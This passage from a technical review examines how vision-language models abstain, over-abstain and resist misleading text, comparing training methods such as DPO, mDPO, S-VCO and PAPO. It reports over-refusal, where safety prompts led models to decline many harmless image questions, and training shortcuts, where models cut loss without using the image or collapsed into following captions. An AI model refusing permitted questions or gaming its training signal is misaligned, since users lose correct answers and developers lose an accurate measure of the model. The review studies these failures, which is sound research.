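The study then trained the models only to answer correctly and added a probe to decide which answers to withhold. At equal coverage, this text-only system averaged 1.5 points less risk than TruthRL and won 17 of 27 comparisons. The lead is narrow, but the probe's threshold can be changed at any time, whereas changing TruthRL's coverage requires retraining. Even retraining with different abstention rewards barely changed its coverage. In Jha and colleagues' text-only models, by contrast, changing the reward moved the abstention rate across the whole range. Their questions listed "I don't know" as an option, which may have made abstention easier to learn.

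Terven and colleagues also compared the two approaches in a text-only model, Qwen3-14B. Compared with a calibrated self-check, a trained selector raised coverage on trivia questions from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. Their reinforcement-learning runs gave no consistent gain. On a second text-only dataset, the selector scored worse than a system that never answers, so a selector can also fail on new data.

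The vision results partly fit this sceptical view. In Zhang's test of ReFrain, refusal training spoiled more answers than it corrected, so its gain can't have come from better answers. But its abstention decisions may not have been better than a selector's either. ReFrain's probe reached 82.9% correct abstention while losing 70 answers with a budget of 1%, and it reached 92.2% while losing 298 at its default threshold. Linear interpolation between these points gives about 86% at 140 lost answers, close to the 87.5% from refusal training.

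VL-Calibration improved both accuracy and ranking, but Xiao and colleagues did not compare it with a probe on a model trained only for accuracy. It is therefore unclear whether it would outperform such a probe, which the text-only results suggest would be the hardest baseline to beat.

### Over-abstention

The main side effect of all these methods is the loss of right answers, and an average can hide which answers are lost. The fine-tuning that preceded Zhang's comparison had corrected 57 errors. Refusal training then lost 34 of those 57 corrected answers (60%), but only about 2% of the other right answers. EmbLoRA lost 17 of the 57, and ReFrain at the 0.5% budget lost 2. Newly learned answers are probably the least stable, so refusal training may undo the improvements a developer has just made.

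An instruction alone can cause heavy over-abstention. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2026) tested three VLMs on ordinary, harmless questions about images, first with a plain prompt and then with a safety prompt that told them to abstain if the answer was uncertain, unsupported or not explicitly visible. The table gives abstention rates on 2,000 questions from each of three benchmarks.

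| Model | VQAv2, plain → safety | GQA, plain → safety | POPE, plain → safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% → 32% | 0% → 28% | 0% → 56% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0% → 13% | 0% → 3% | 0% → 4% |
| Phi-3-Vision | 7% → 44% | 4% → 40% | 6% → 36% |

Qwen3-VL-8B declined more than half of POPE's simple yes/no questions. Gupta and Chakraborty describe cases where a model declined to name clearly visible objects that it had named under the plain prompt. Their comparison covers every question the model had answered, right or wrong, so some of the abstentions would have prevented errors. At a penalty of 3, the safety prompt would break even only if at least a quarter of the abstentions replaced wrong answers, which is 8 of Qwen's 32 points on VQAv2.

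One argument that models still have the right answer available when they abstain is that corrupting the image changes the score of the first word they write. But when a model abstains, that word is part of the refusal. The test therefore shows that the image affects the refusal, which is weaker evidence that the model had the right answer available than an effect on the answer itself would be.

### Which errors these methods address

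ReFrain, CLIP-UP and Dr. No target unanswerable questions, and most of their tests use multiple-choice questions that have been made unsolvable. ReFrain's probe learns to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, regardless of what the model answers. "What colour is the banana?" is answerable when the image shows a blue banana, so the probe probably won't stop the model from wrongly answering "yellow". Zhang's scoring wouldn't give credit for abstaining there either, because it counts "none of the above" as wrong on an answerable question.

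Even within one model, the signal that predicts a wrong answer can differ from the signal that identifies an unanswerable question. Zhang replaced ReFrain's probe with one that predicts whether the answer is right, using the model's states for the real image and for a black one. The new probe's AUROC for correctness was 0.90, but at the 0.5% budget it raised correct abstention on unanswerable questions only from 54.6% to 58.2%, compared with 74.1% for the original probe. Developers who want to catch both kinds of failure may need two scores.

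VL-Calibration and the text-only rewards for right and wrong answers do target likely errors. In principle, they could reduce the errors a model makes when it confidently gives the usual answer, but only if that answer is wrong for enough of the training questions. If the bananas in the training set are all yellow, for example, the model gets the full reward for answering "yellow" with high confidence.

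None of the vision experiments includes a user who argues with the model. A detector of missing evidence would not help in such a case, because no evidence is missing. A score trained on single questions has also not been trained to distinguish a user's valid correction from a mistaken one.

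## Training a model to use the image and resist pressure

Abstention can't remove an error the model makes with full confidence, so some errors will go away only if the model learns to answer better. What it has to learn depends on the kind of error.

| Error | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder loses a detail | Retrain the encoder, or show it an enlarged crop | Hong and Quan propose retraining but do not test it |
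| The model takes a language shortcut | Train on examples or objectives that make the answer depend on the image | Several methods raise scores on visual tests, mostly by a few points |
| The model makes up an answer about a blank image | Preference training | Two attempts failed, but one newer model family almost always refuses |
| The model defers to misleading text | Train on a mix of true and false text | Helps against false captions, with an unclear effect on valid corrections |

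### Details the encoder loses

If the encoder turns an open car door and a closed one into the same tokens, no amount of training on the language model will let it distinguish them. That requires changing the encoder or giving it a better picture.

Zooming in, as the models in *SIEVES* do, can give the encoder more detail without retraining it. Suppose an encoder uses patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and shrinking the photo to fit leaves the date on the milk carton at 28 by 14 pixels, or two patches. If the original photo has four times the resolution in each direction, a crop from it gives the date 112 by 56 pixels, or 32 patches. If the original is no sharper than the shrunk photo, enlarging the crop adds no information.

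A better encoder would do little to fix errors in which the language model receives the evidence but doesn't use it. Veikherman and colleagues' attention experiment suggests that these errors need a different remedy, because it corrected twice as large a share of errors when the evidence was encoded as when it was not.

### How preference training can ignore the image

Preference training gives a model two responses to the same prompt and teaches it to favour one of them. The most common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy of the starting model, π₀. For a response y to an image m and a question q, let

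s(y, m) = ln [π(y | m, q) / π₀(y | m, q)].

This is positive if training has made the response more likely. With y⁺ as the preferred response and y⁻ as the rejected one, the loss is

−ln σ(β[s(y⁺, m) − s(y⁻, m)]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Before training, both s terms are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training makes the preferred response 150 times as likely and the rejected one 1/150 as likely, the difference in brackets is about 10, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.31.

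The model can lower this loss without looking at the image. If "The car is red" is the preferred response and "The image is black" the rejected one, a model that learns to name a colour regardless of the image will satisfy the pair. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *mDPO* by removing every image from 10,000 preference pairs and training Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small VLM, on the text alone. Its score on MMHalBench, a test for made-up content, was about the same as after training with the images, or slightly better.

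### Two failed attempts

Hong and Quan used DPO to try to stop Qwen2.5-VL-7B from making up answers about blank images. They took 3,087 questions from a pool of 5,045, all separate from their test set. For each question, the preferred response was the model's answer to the real image and the rejected one was its answer to a black frame.

Accuracy on ordinary images fell slightly, from 72.1% to 71.1%, or ten fewer correct answers in a test of 1,000. But the share of black frames for which the model made up an answer rose from 45.8% to 99.7%.

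A labelling error probably explains much of this. The training questions were supposed to be cases of visual sycophancy. To find them, Hong and Quan counted the model's reply as made up if the model gave it a higher likelihood than a fixed refusal sentence. But a model nearly always gives its own reply a higher likelihood than a sentence someone else wrote, even when that reply is itself a refusal. As a result, thousands of refusals were labelled as visual sycophancy.

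Hong and Quan have since corrected the labels in their test set. They withdrew the claim that no model refuses, and now count 47.8% of all cases as robust refusal. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the old rule labelled 72.4% of the test cases as visual sycophancy, but 46.9 of those 72.4 percentage points were refusals. If the training questions had the same mix, the rejected response was a refusal in about 2,000 of the 3,087 pairs. The training would then have taught the model not to refuse, so we would expect the rise to 99.7%.

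The other measurements fit this explanation. After training, the model's own reply to a black frame was about 55 times as likely per token as the best refusal sentence, compared with 4 times before. The black frame still made refusal sentences much more likely than a real image did, so the model could still detect it.

In a second attempt, Hong and Quan used the same questions but trained the model to prefer successful step-by-step reasoning over its original made-up answer. Overall accuracy fell by 10.7 points to 61.4%. Accuracy on complex reasoning rose by 24 points, but accuracy on yes/no questions about whether an object was present fell from 85.4% to 46.3%, which is below chance. Given the number of questions of each type, accuracy on the spatial and counting questions must also have fallen, by roughly 7 or 8 points.

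Hong and Quan say the model had learned that "no" is the safer answer and had become uniformly cautious on the yes/no questions. A model can learn this without using the image, since the preferred and rejected responses also differ in length, style and caution. But the caution didn't extend to other tests. When the model received an unrelated photo containing none of the objects in the question, it described them as present in 49.2% of cases, up from 15.1%.

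Hong and Quan conclude that training on the output changes which response wins without changing how the model uses the image. The experiments support this only for the pairs and the one model they tested. A fairer test would pair the black frame with a refusal as the preferred response and a made-up colour as the rejected one. It would also include real images where the colour is the preferred response. The model could then satisfy both kinds of pair only by telling the images apart.

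### Making the image decide the preference

mDPO adds pairs in which the response stays the same and only the image differs. The preferred image, m⁺, is the original, and the rejected image, m⁻, is a random crop of less than 20% of it. The extra loss is

−ln σ(β[s(y⁺, m⁺) − s(y⁺, m⁻)]).

If training makes the response more likely by the same factor for every image, the two terms cancel and this loss stays at 0.69. Training can lower the loss only by making the model respond differently to the two images.

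mDPO also has a term that keeps the preferred response from becoming less likely than it was before training. Ordinary DPO cares only about the difference between the two responses, so it can lower the likelihood of both as long as the rejected one falls further.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained two small models on 10,000 preference pairs. One of their tests, AMBER, measures both the made-up objects in a model's image descriptions and the share of real objects that the descriptions mention.

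| Model | Training | Made-up content, MMHalBench | Made-up content, AMBER | Real objects mentioned, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-v1.0-3B | None | 58% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| Bunny-v1.0-3B | DPO | 56% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| Bunny-v1.0-3B | mDPO | 42% | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 57% | 34.7% | 51.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO | 65% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | mDPO | 54% | 24.5% | 52.4% |

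Part of Bunny's improvement may come from mentioning fewer objects overall, since it also mentioned fewer of those present in the image. This resembles abstention, except that the model leaves out single objects instead of whole answers. LLaVA-1.5 mentioned slightly more real objects than before and fewer nonexistent ones, so its improvement on AMBER can't be explained this way.

### Pairs of images that differ in one detail

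Cropped images are easy to recognise, so the model could satisfy mDPO's image pairs by making every response less likely when the picture looks damaged, without checking whether the response fits the picture.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, replace the crops with ordinary-looking images that contradict the response. One image might show a dog and the other a cat in the same place, each with its own matching description. Their method, S-VCO, uses two losses for each description y. With m as its matching image, m′ as the other image and ∅ for no image, these are

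attend: −ln σ(β₁[s(y, m) − s(y, ∅)])

reject: −ln σ(β₂[s(y, ∅) − s(y, m′)]).

The method then swaps the roles of the images and repeats both losses for the other description. This blocks the shortcut that the crops allow, in which the model makes every description less likely whenever it sees the edited image. That shortcut now lowers the "reject" loss for one description but raises the "attend" loss for the other.

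The training set has about 11,000 pairs of images that differ in object, attribute, number or position. Wu and colleagues selected most of these pairs by requiring that a CLIP-type encoder represent the two images as similar (above 0.7) and that DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, represent them as different (below 0.5). The images in a pair therefore tend to differ in details that VLMs often miss.

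The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, followed by the newer LLaVA-Next-Interleave-7B. "Standard pairs" are ordinary preference data. CVBench tests counting and spatial relations, TextVQA tests reading text in photos, and ScienceQA contains school science questions that seldom need the image.

| Training | Made-up content | CVBench | MMVP | TextVQA | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% / 46% | 59.3 / 67.6 | 56.0 / 69.0 | 46.4 / 58.6 | 66.8 / 74.8 |
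| DPO, standard pairs | 65% / 48% | 57.0 / 68.1 | 54.3 / 70.0 | 49.2 / 59.2 | 66.7 / 74.8 |
| mDPO, standard pairs | 57% / 42% | 53.2 / 68.0 | 50.3 / 69.0 | 41.7 / 59.0 | 66.5 / 74.5 |
| DPO, contrasting images | 53% / 38% | 63.2 / 68.8 | 55.0 / 71.3 | 49.4 / 59.8 | 66.1 / 73.8 |
| mDPO, contrasting images | 56% / 38% | 59.4 / 70.0 | 55.3 / 70.0 | 46.4 / 59.4 | 66.8 / 74.7 |
| S-VCO, contrasting images | 46% / 35% | 63.5 / 71.0 | 56.0 / 73.0 | 49.2 / 60.3 | 67.2 / 73.9 |

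Training with S-VCO led to the least made-up content and lowered scores by at most about one point on any of these accuracy tests. mDPO with standard pairs, by contrast, lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 5 to 6 points on CVBench, MMVP and TextVQA, a drop that hallucination tests alone would not reveal.

Wu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 8.6% for the newer model. The two scores from the hallucination test account for more than half of that average. Accuracy gains are smaller, at 0.7 to 4 points on the tests that depend on the image.

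Much of the benefit comes from the data, since ordinary DPO on the contrasting images achieves more than half of S-VCO's average gain for both models. But when Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the newer model on the same images to reproduce both descriptions, its average score fell by 2%. Leaving out the swapped half of S-VCO reduced its gain from 8.6% to 6.0%.

Of these tests, MMVP comes closest to testing for lost detail. S-VCO raised the newer model's score by 4 points, or 12 questions, and left LLaVA-1.5's unchanged. Training can therefore sometimes help a model use faint differences, but this result is weak evidence that training can substitute for a better encoder.

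### Reinforcement learning that rewards dependence on the image

Reinforcement learning for visual reasoning usually scores only the final answer. *NAS-PO* (2026) points out that such a reward doesn't distinguish a shortcut to the right answer from a careful look at the image, or a perception failure from a reasoning failure.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 errors made by a model trained this way and attributed 67% of them to misreading the image. Their method, PAPO, keeps the same reward but adds a term to the training objective:

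1. The model writes several responses to a question about an image, and the usual reward scores their final answers.
2. The method hides a random 60% of the image's patches.
3. For each response o, it computes the ratio r of the response's probability with the full image to its probability with the masked image.
4. It adds γ(r − ln r − 1) to the objective, where γ is a small weight. Training therefore favours responses whose probability depends on the image.

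If masking the image doesn't change the response's probability, r is 1 and the extra term is zero. If the response is ten times as likely with the full image, the term is 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7 before weighting. If it is ten times *less* likely with the full image, the term is still positive, at 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4. The term measures only whether the image affects the response, so the ordinary reward is still needed to check whether the model read the image correctly.

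The table compares training on 39,000 visual reasoning problems with and without this term. DAPO is a variant of GRPO. Wang, Guo and colleagues screened the tests by hand to find those that depend most on the image.

| Model and method | General tests, without → with PAPO | Image-dependent tests, without → with PAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO | 51.9% → 53.4% | 43.0% → 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 62.5% → 63.5% | 54.1% → 59.4% |
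| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, DAPO | 55.0% → 57.1% | 49.1% → 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DAPO | 57.6% → 65.8% | 51.8% → 59.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, GRPO | 49.1% → 51.4% | 44.0% → 46.7% |

The gain from PAPO is larger on the image-dependent tests in four of the five comparisons, as the method should produce. The 7B model with DAPO seems to gain most, but its training without PAPO collapsed partway through, so the comparison overstates PAPO's benefit. For the 7B model with GRPO, one counting test rose from 73.9% to 89.8% and accounted for about 60% of the total gain. In the hand-checked errors, misreadings of the image fell by 30.5%.

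The extra term can also ruin a model. It has no upper limit, so training can keep increasing it even when the answers stop making sense. Raising γ from 0.02 to 0.04 cut the 3B model's overall accuracy to 34.4%, compared with 47.9% without PAPO. A 7B model trained at 0.02 without further safeguards collapsed and wrote words unrelated to the question. Wang, Guo and colleagues prevented this collapse at moderate weights by penalising high entropy with both the full and the masked image.

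Completely black images worked less well than partly masked ones and made collapse more likely. Wang, Guo and colleagues suggest that a black image teaches the model to attend to the image regardless of its content.

PAPO also doesn't necessarily lead to honest refusals. Visual sycophancy and robust refusal both require the output to depend on the image, so a method that only increases this dependence could replace a language shortcut with either behavior.

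Later methods make the extra signal more selective. *CPPO* (2026) contrasts an altered image that removes the relevant information with one that preserves it, and applies its loss only to words that depend on perception. The contrast could discourage a model from reacting to every change in the pixels. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) measures how much each word depends on the image and uses this to decide which words get credit for a right answer. In a geometry solution, for example, a length read from the diagram should depend on the image far more than the word "therefore" does.

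### Shortcuts without retraining

None of the tests of S-VCO or PAPO consists of familiar objects with an unfamiliar feature, like the blue banana. Their results show that the models use the image better in general, but not that they now resist a strong expectation.

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tests this more directly, without retraining. It puts 16 worked examples in the prompt and compares accuracy on ordinary images with accuracy on images that contradict what is typical. For a model with 235 billion parameters, the examples raised accuracy by 27.2 points on the contradictory images and 2.9 points on the ordinary ones. For a model with 32 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 15.1 points on the contradictory images but fell by 1.6 points on the ordinary ones.

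Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall sharply, so the models probably had not simply learned to reject the typical answer. The gains at 4 and 8 billion parameters were smaller and less specific to the contradictory images. The paper suggests that small models use the examples mainly to learn the answer format. The method also makes every prompt longer and requires suitable examples.

### Training against misleading text

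Better use of the image should help a model resist false text, but reinforcement learning on visual problems doesn't guarantee it. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested five open models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. They added a false caption to questions about counting and spatial relations. In one example from the paper's supplementary material, the question is how many chairs are in the image, and the added caption wrongly gives the number as five.

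False captions lowered accuracy substantially, and warning the models that the caption might be wrong restored some of it. True captions raised accuracy, but the same warning reduced the gain. The models were therefore using the captions as evidence but giving them too much weight.

Zhao and colleagues also added an "I'm not sure" option and told the models to choose it when unsure. The table shows results averaged over five datasets.

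| Model | Abstained, no caption | Abstained, false caption | Change in accuracy from adding the option, false caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceR | 6.3% | 6.7% | −0.4 points |
| Video-R1 | 5.4% | 8.0% | −0.9 points |
| Vision-R1 | 0.6% | 0.3% | −1.7 points |
| VLAA-Thinker | 4.7% | 5.3% | −3.6 points |
| ViGoRL-Spatial | 8.1% | 9.9% | −2.1 points |

Zhao and colleagues take the lower accuracy as a sign that abstention doesn't solve the problem, but accuracy counts an abstention as an error. If ViGoRL-Spatial's other answers stayed the same, its abstentions replaced about 2 right answers and 8 wrong ones per hundred questions, which would improve its score at most penalties for wrong answers. The abstention rates are better evidence for their conclusion. A false caption raised them by less than 3 points, so the models seldom abstained in response to the conflict.

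A model's confidence without the caption is also a weak predictor of which correct answers it will keep when given a false caption. Zhao and colleagues measured confidence by the entropy of the answer options, and the AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.71.

Four closed models (o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro) lost less accuracy than the open ones. They often detected the conflict but sometimes explained it away, for example by calling a cooler a "bucket" to match the caption. Their accuracy figures exclude unanswered questions, so any refusals don't lower the figures.

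To train a model to resist misleading text, Zhao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on about 47,000 spatial and counting questions and 2,100 geometry problems. Each time a spatial or counting question was used, it had a 10% chance of having a false caption, 10% a true caption, 10% a false start to the model's reasoning and 10% a true start. Otherwise it was unaltered.

The resulting model came close to its normal accuracy when captions were false, and did about as well on unaltered questions as a model trained without the additions. It improved less when the false text was the start of its own reasoning, perhaps because models learn to continue a line of reasoning. Results varied greatly between training runs, sometimes more than they varied between choices of training data.

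Another version rewarded the model only if its answer was right and agreed with its reasoning. Combined with the added captions, this reward made training collapse into a shortcut, in which the model followed the true captions and reasoning because doing so easily satisfied both conditions.

### Would the model still accept a valid correction?

Zhao and colleagues included true captions because a model trained only with false ones could learn to reject whatever the caption claimed. On a question with two options, it would then always be right without using the image. With equal numbers of true and false captions, rejecting the caption is right only half the time.

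The mix doesn't stop the model from ignoring captions altogether, however, and on two-option questions that is the best policy. Suppose a caption is true with probability r and otherwise names one of the wrong options at random. With k options, the earlier formula for the weight of a user's claim becomes

u = ln[r(k − 1)/(1 − r)].

With two options and r = 0.5, u is ln 1 = 0, so the caption carries no information. With four options and the same r, u is ln 3 ≈ 1.1. If real users are right 80% of the time, the correct weight with four options is ln 12 ≈ 2.5.

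In the chairs example, the image favours "three" over "four" with log-odds of 2. A model that learned a weight of 1.1 for the user's claim still favours "three", with log-odds of 0.9. With the correct weight for this user, the log-odds become −0.5, which favours "four". Training on text that is less reliable than real users would therefore make the model give too little weight to what users say.

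The main results for the retrained model cover false captions, false reasoning and unaltered questions, so they don't show whether it still benefits from true captions.

The same doubt applies to training against user pressure. Li and colleagues trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 to resist users who propose a wrong answer. A version that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on a test of this resistance, but it would also reject every valid correction. The original model accepted nearly all valid corrections. The training data should therefore include users who are right about as often as real users are.

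### What Qwen3-VL's refusals suggest

Qwen3-VL, a newer model family, refuses to answer questions about black frames in 93–98% of Hong and Quan's cases. The table shows the share of made-up answers for three kinds of replacement image and the accuracy on real images.

| Model | Accuracy, real image | Made up, black frame | Made up, random noise | Made up, unrelated photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.1% | 45.8% | 67.9% | 15.1% |
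| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.5% | 40.4% | 9.4% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.1% | 4.7% | 2.6% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 75.8% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 14.3% |

Hong and Quan suggest that post-training, the stages after pretraining that shape how a model responds, explains the difference. They call this a hypothesis because their data can't separate its effect from those of other changes between the two generations, which could include the encoder, the architecture and the pretraining data.

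Some of their results fit it. Between the two smaller models, made-up answers about black frames fell by 41 points while accuracy rose by only 3, so the models seem to differ more in when they answer than in how well they interpret images. LLaVA-NeXT-7B made up an answer for only 14.2% of black frames despite an accuracy of 68.1%, so a model doesn't need to be especially accurate to refuse. A direct test would run the same black frames through one model before and after each stage of post-training, which would keep the encoder and pretraining fixed.

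If the hypothesis is right, training on responses can teach a model to refuse, and Hong and Quan's DPO runs failed more because of their training pairs than because of any limit of the approach.

The skill seems narrow, though. Qwen3-VL-32B almost never made up an answer for a black frame or noise, but it did so for 14.3% of the unrelated photos, more often than the older Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Users are much more likely to send an unrelated photo than a black frame, and because such a photo looks normal, the model has to notice that the object in the question is missing.
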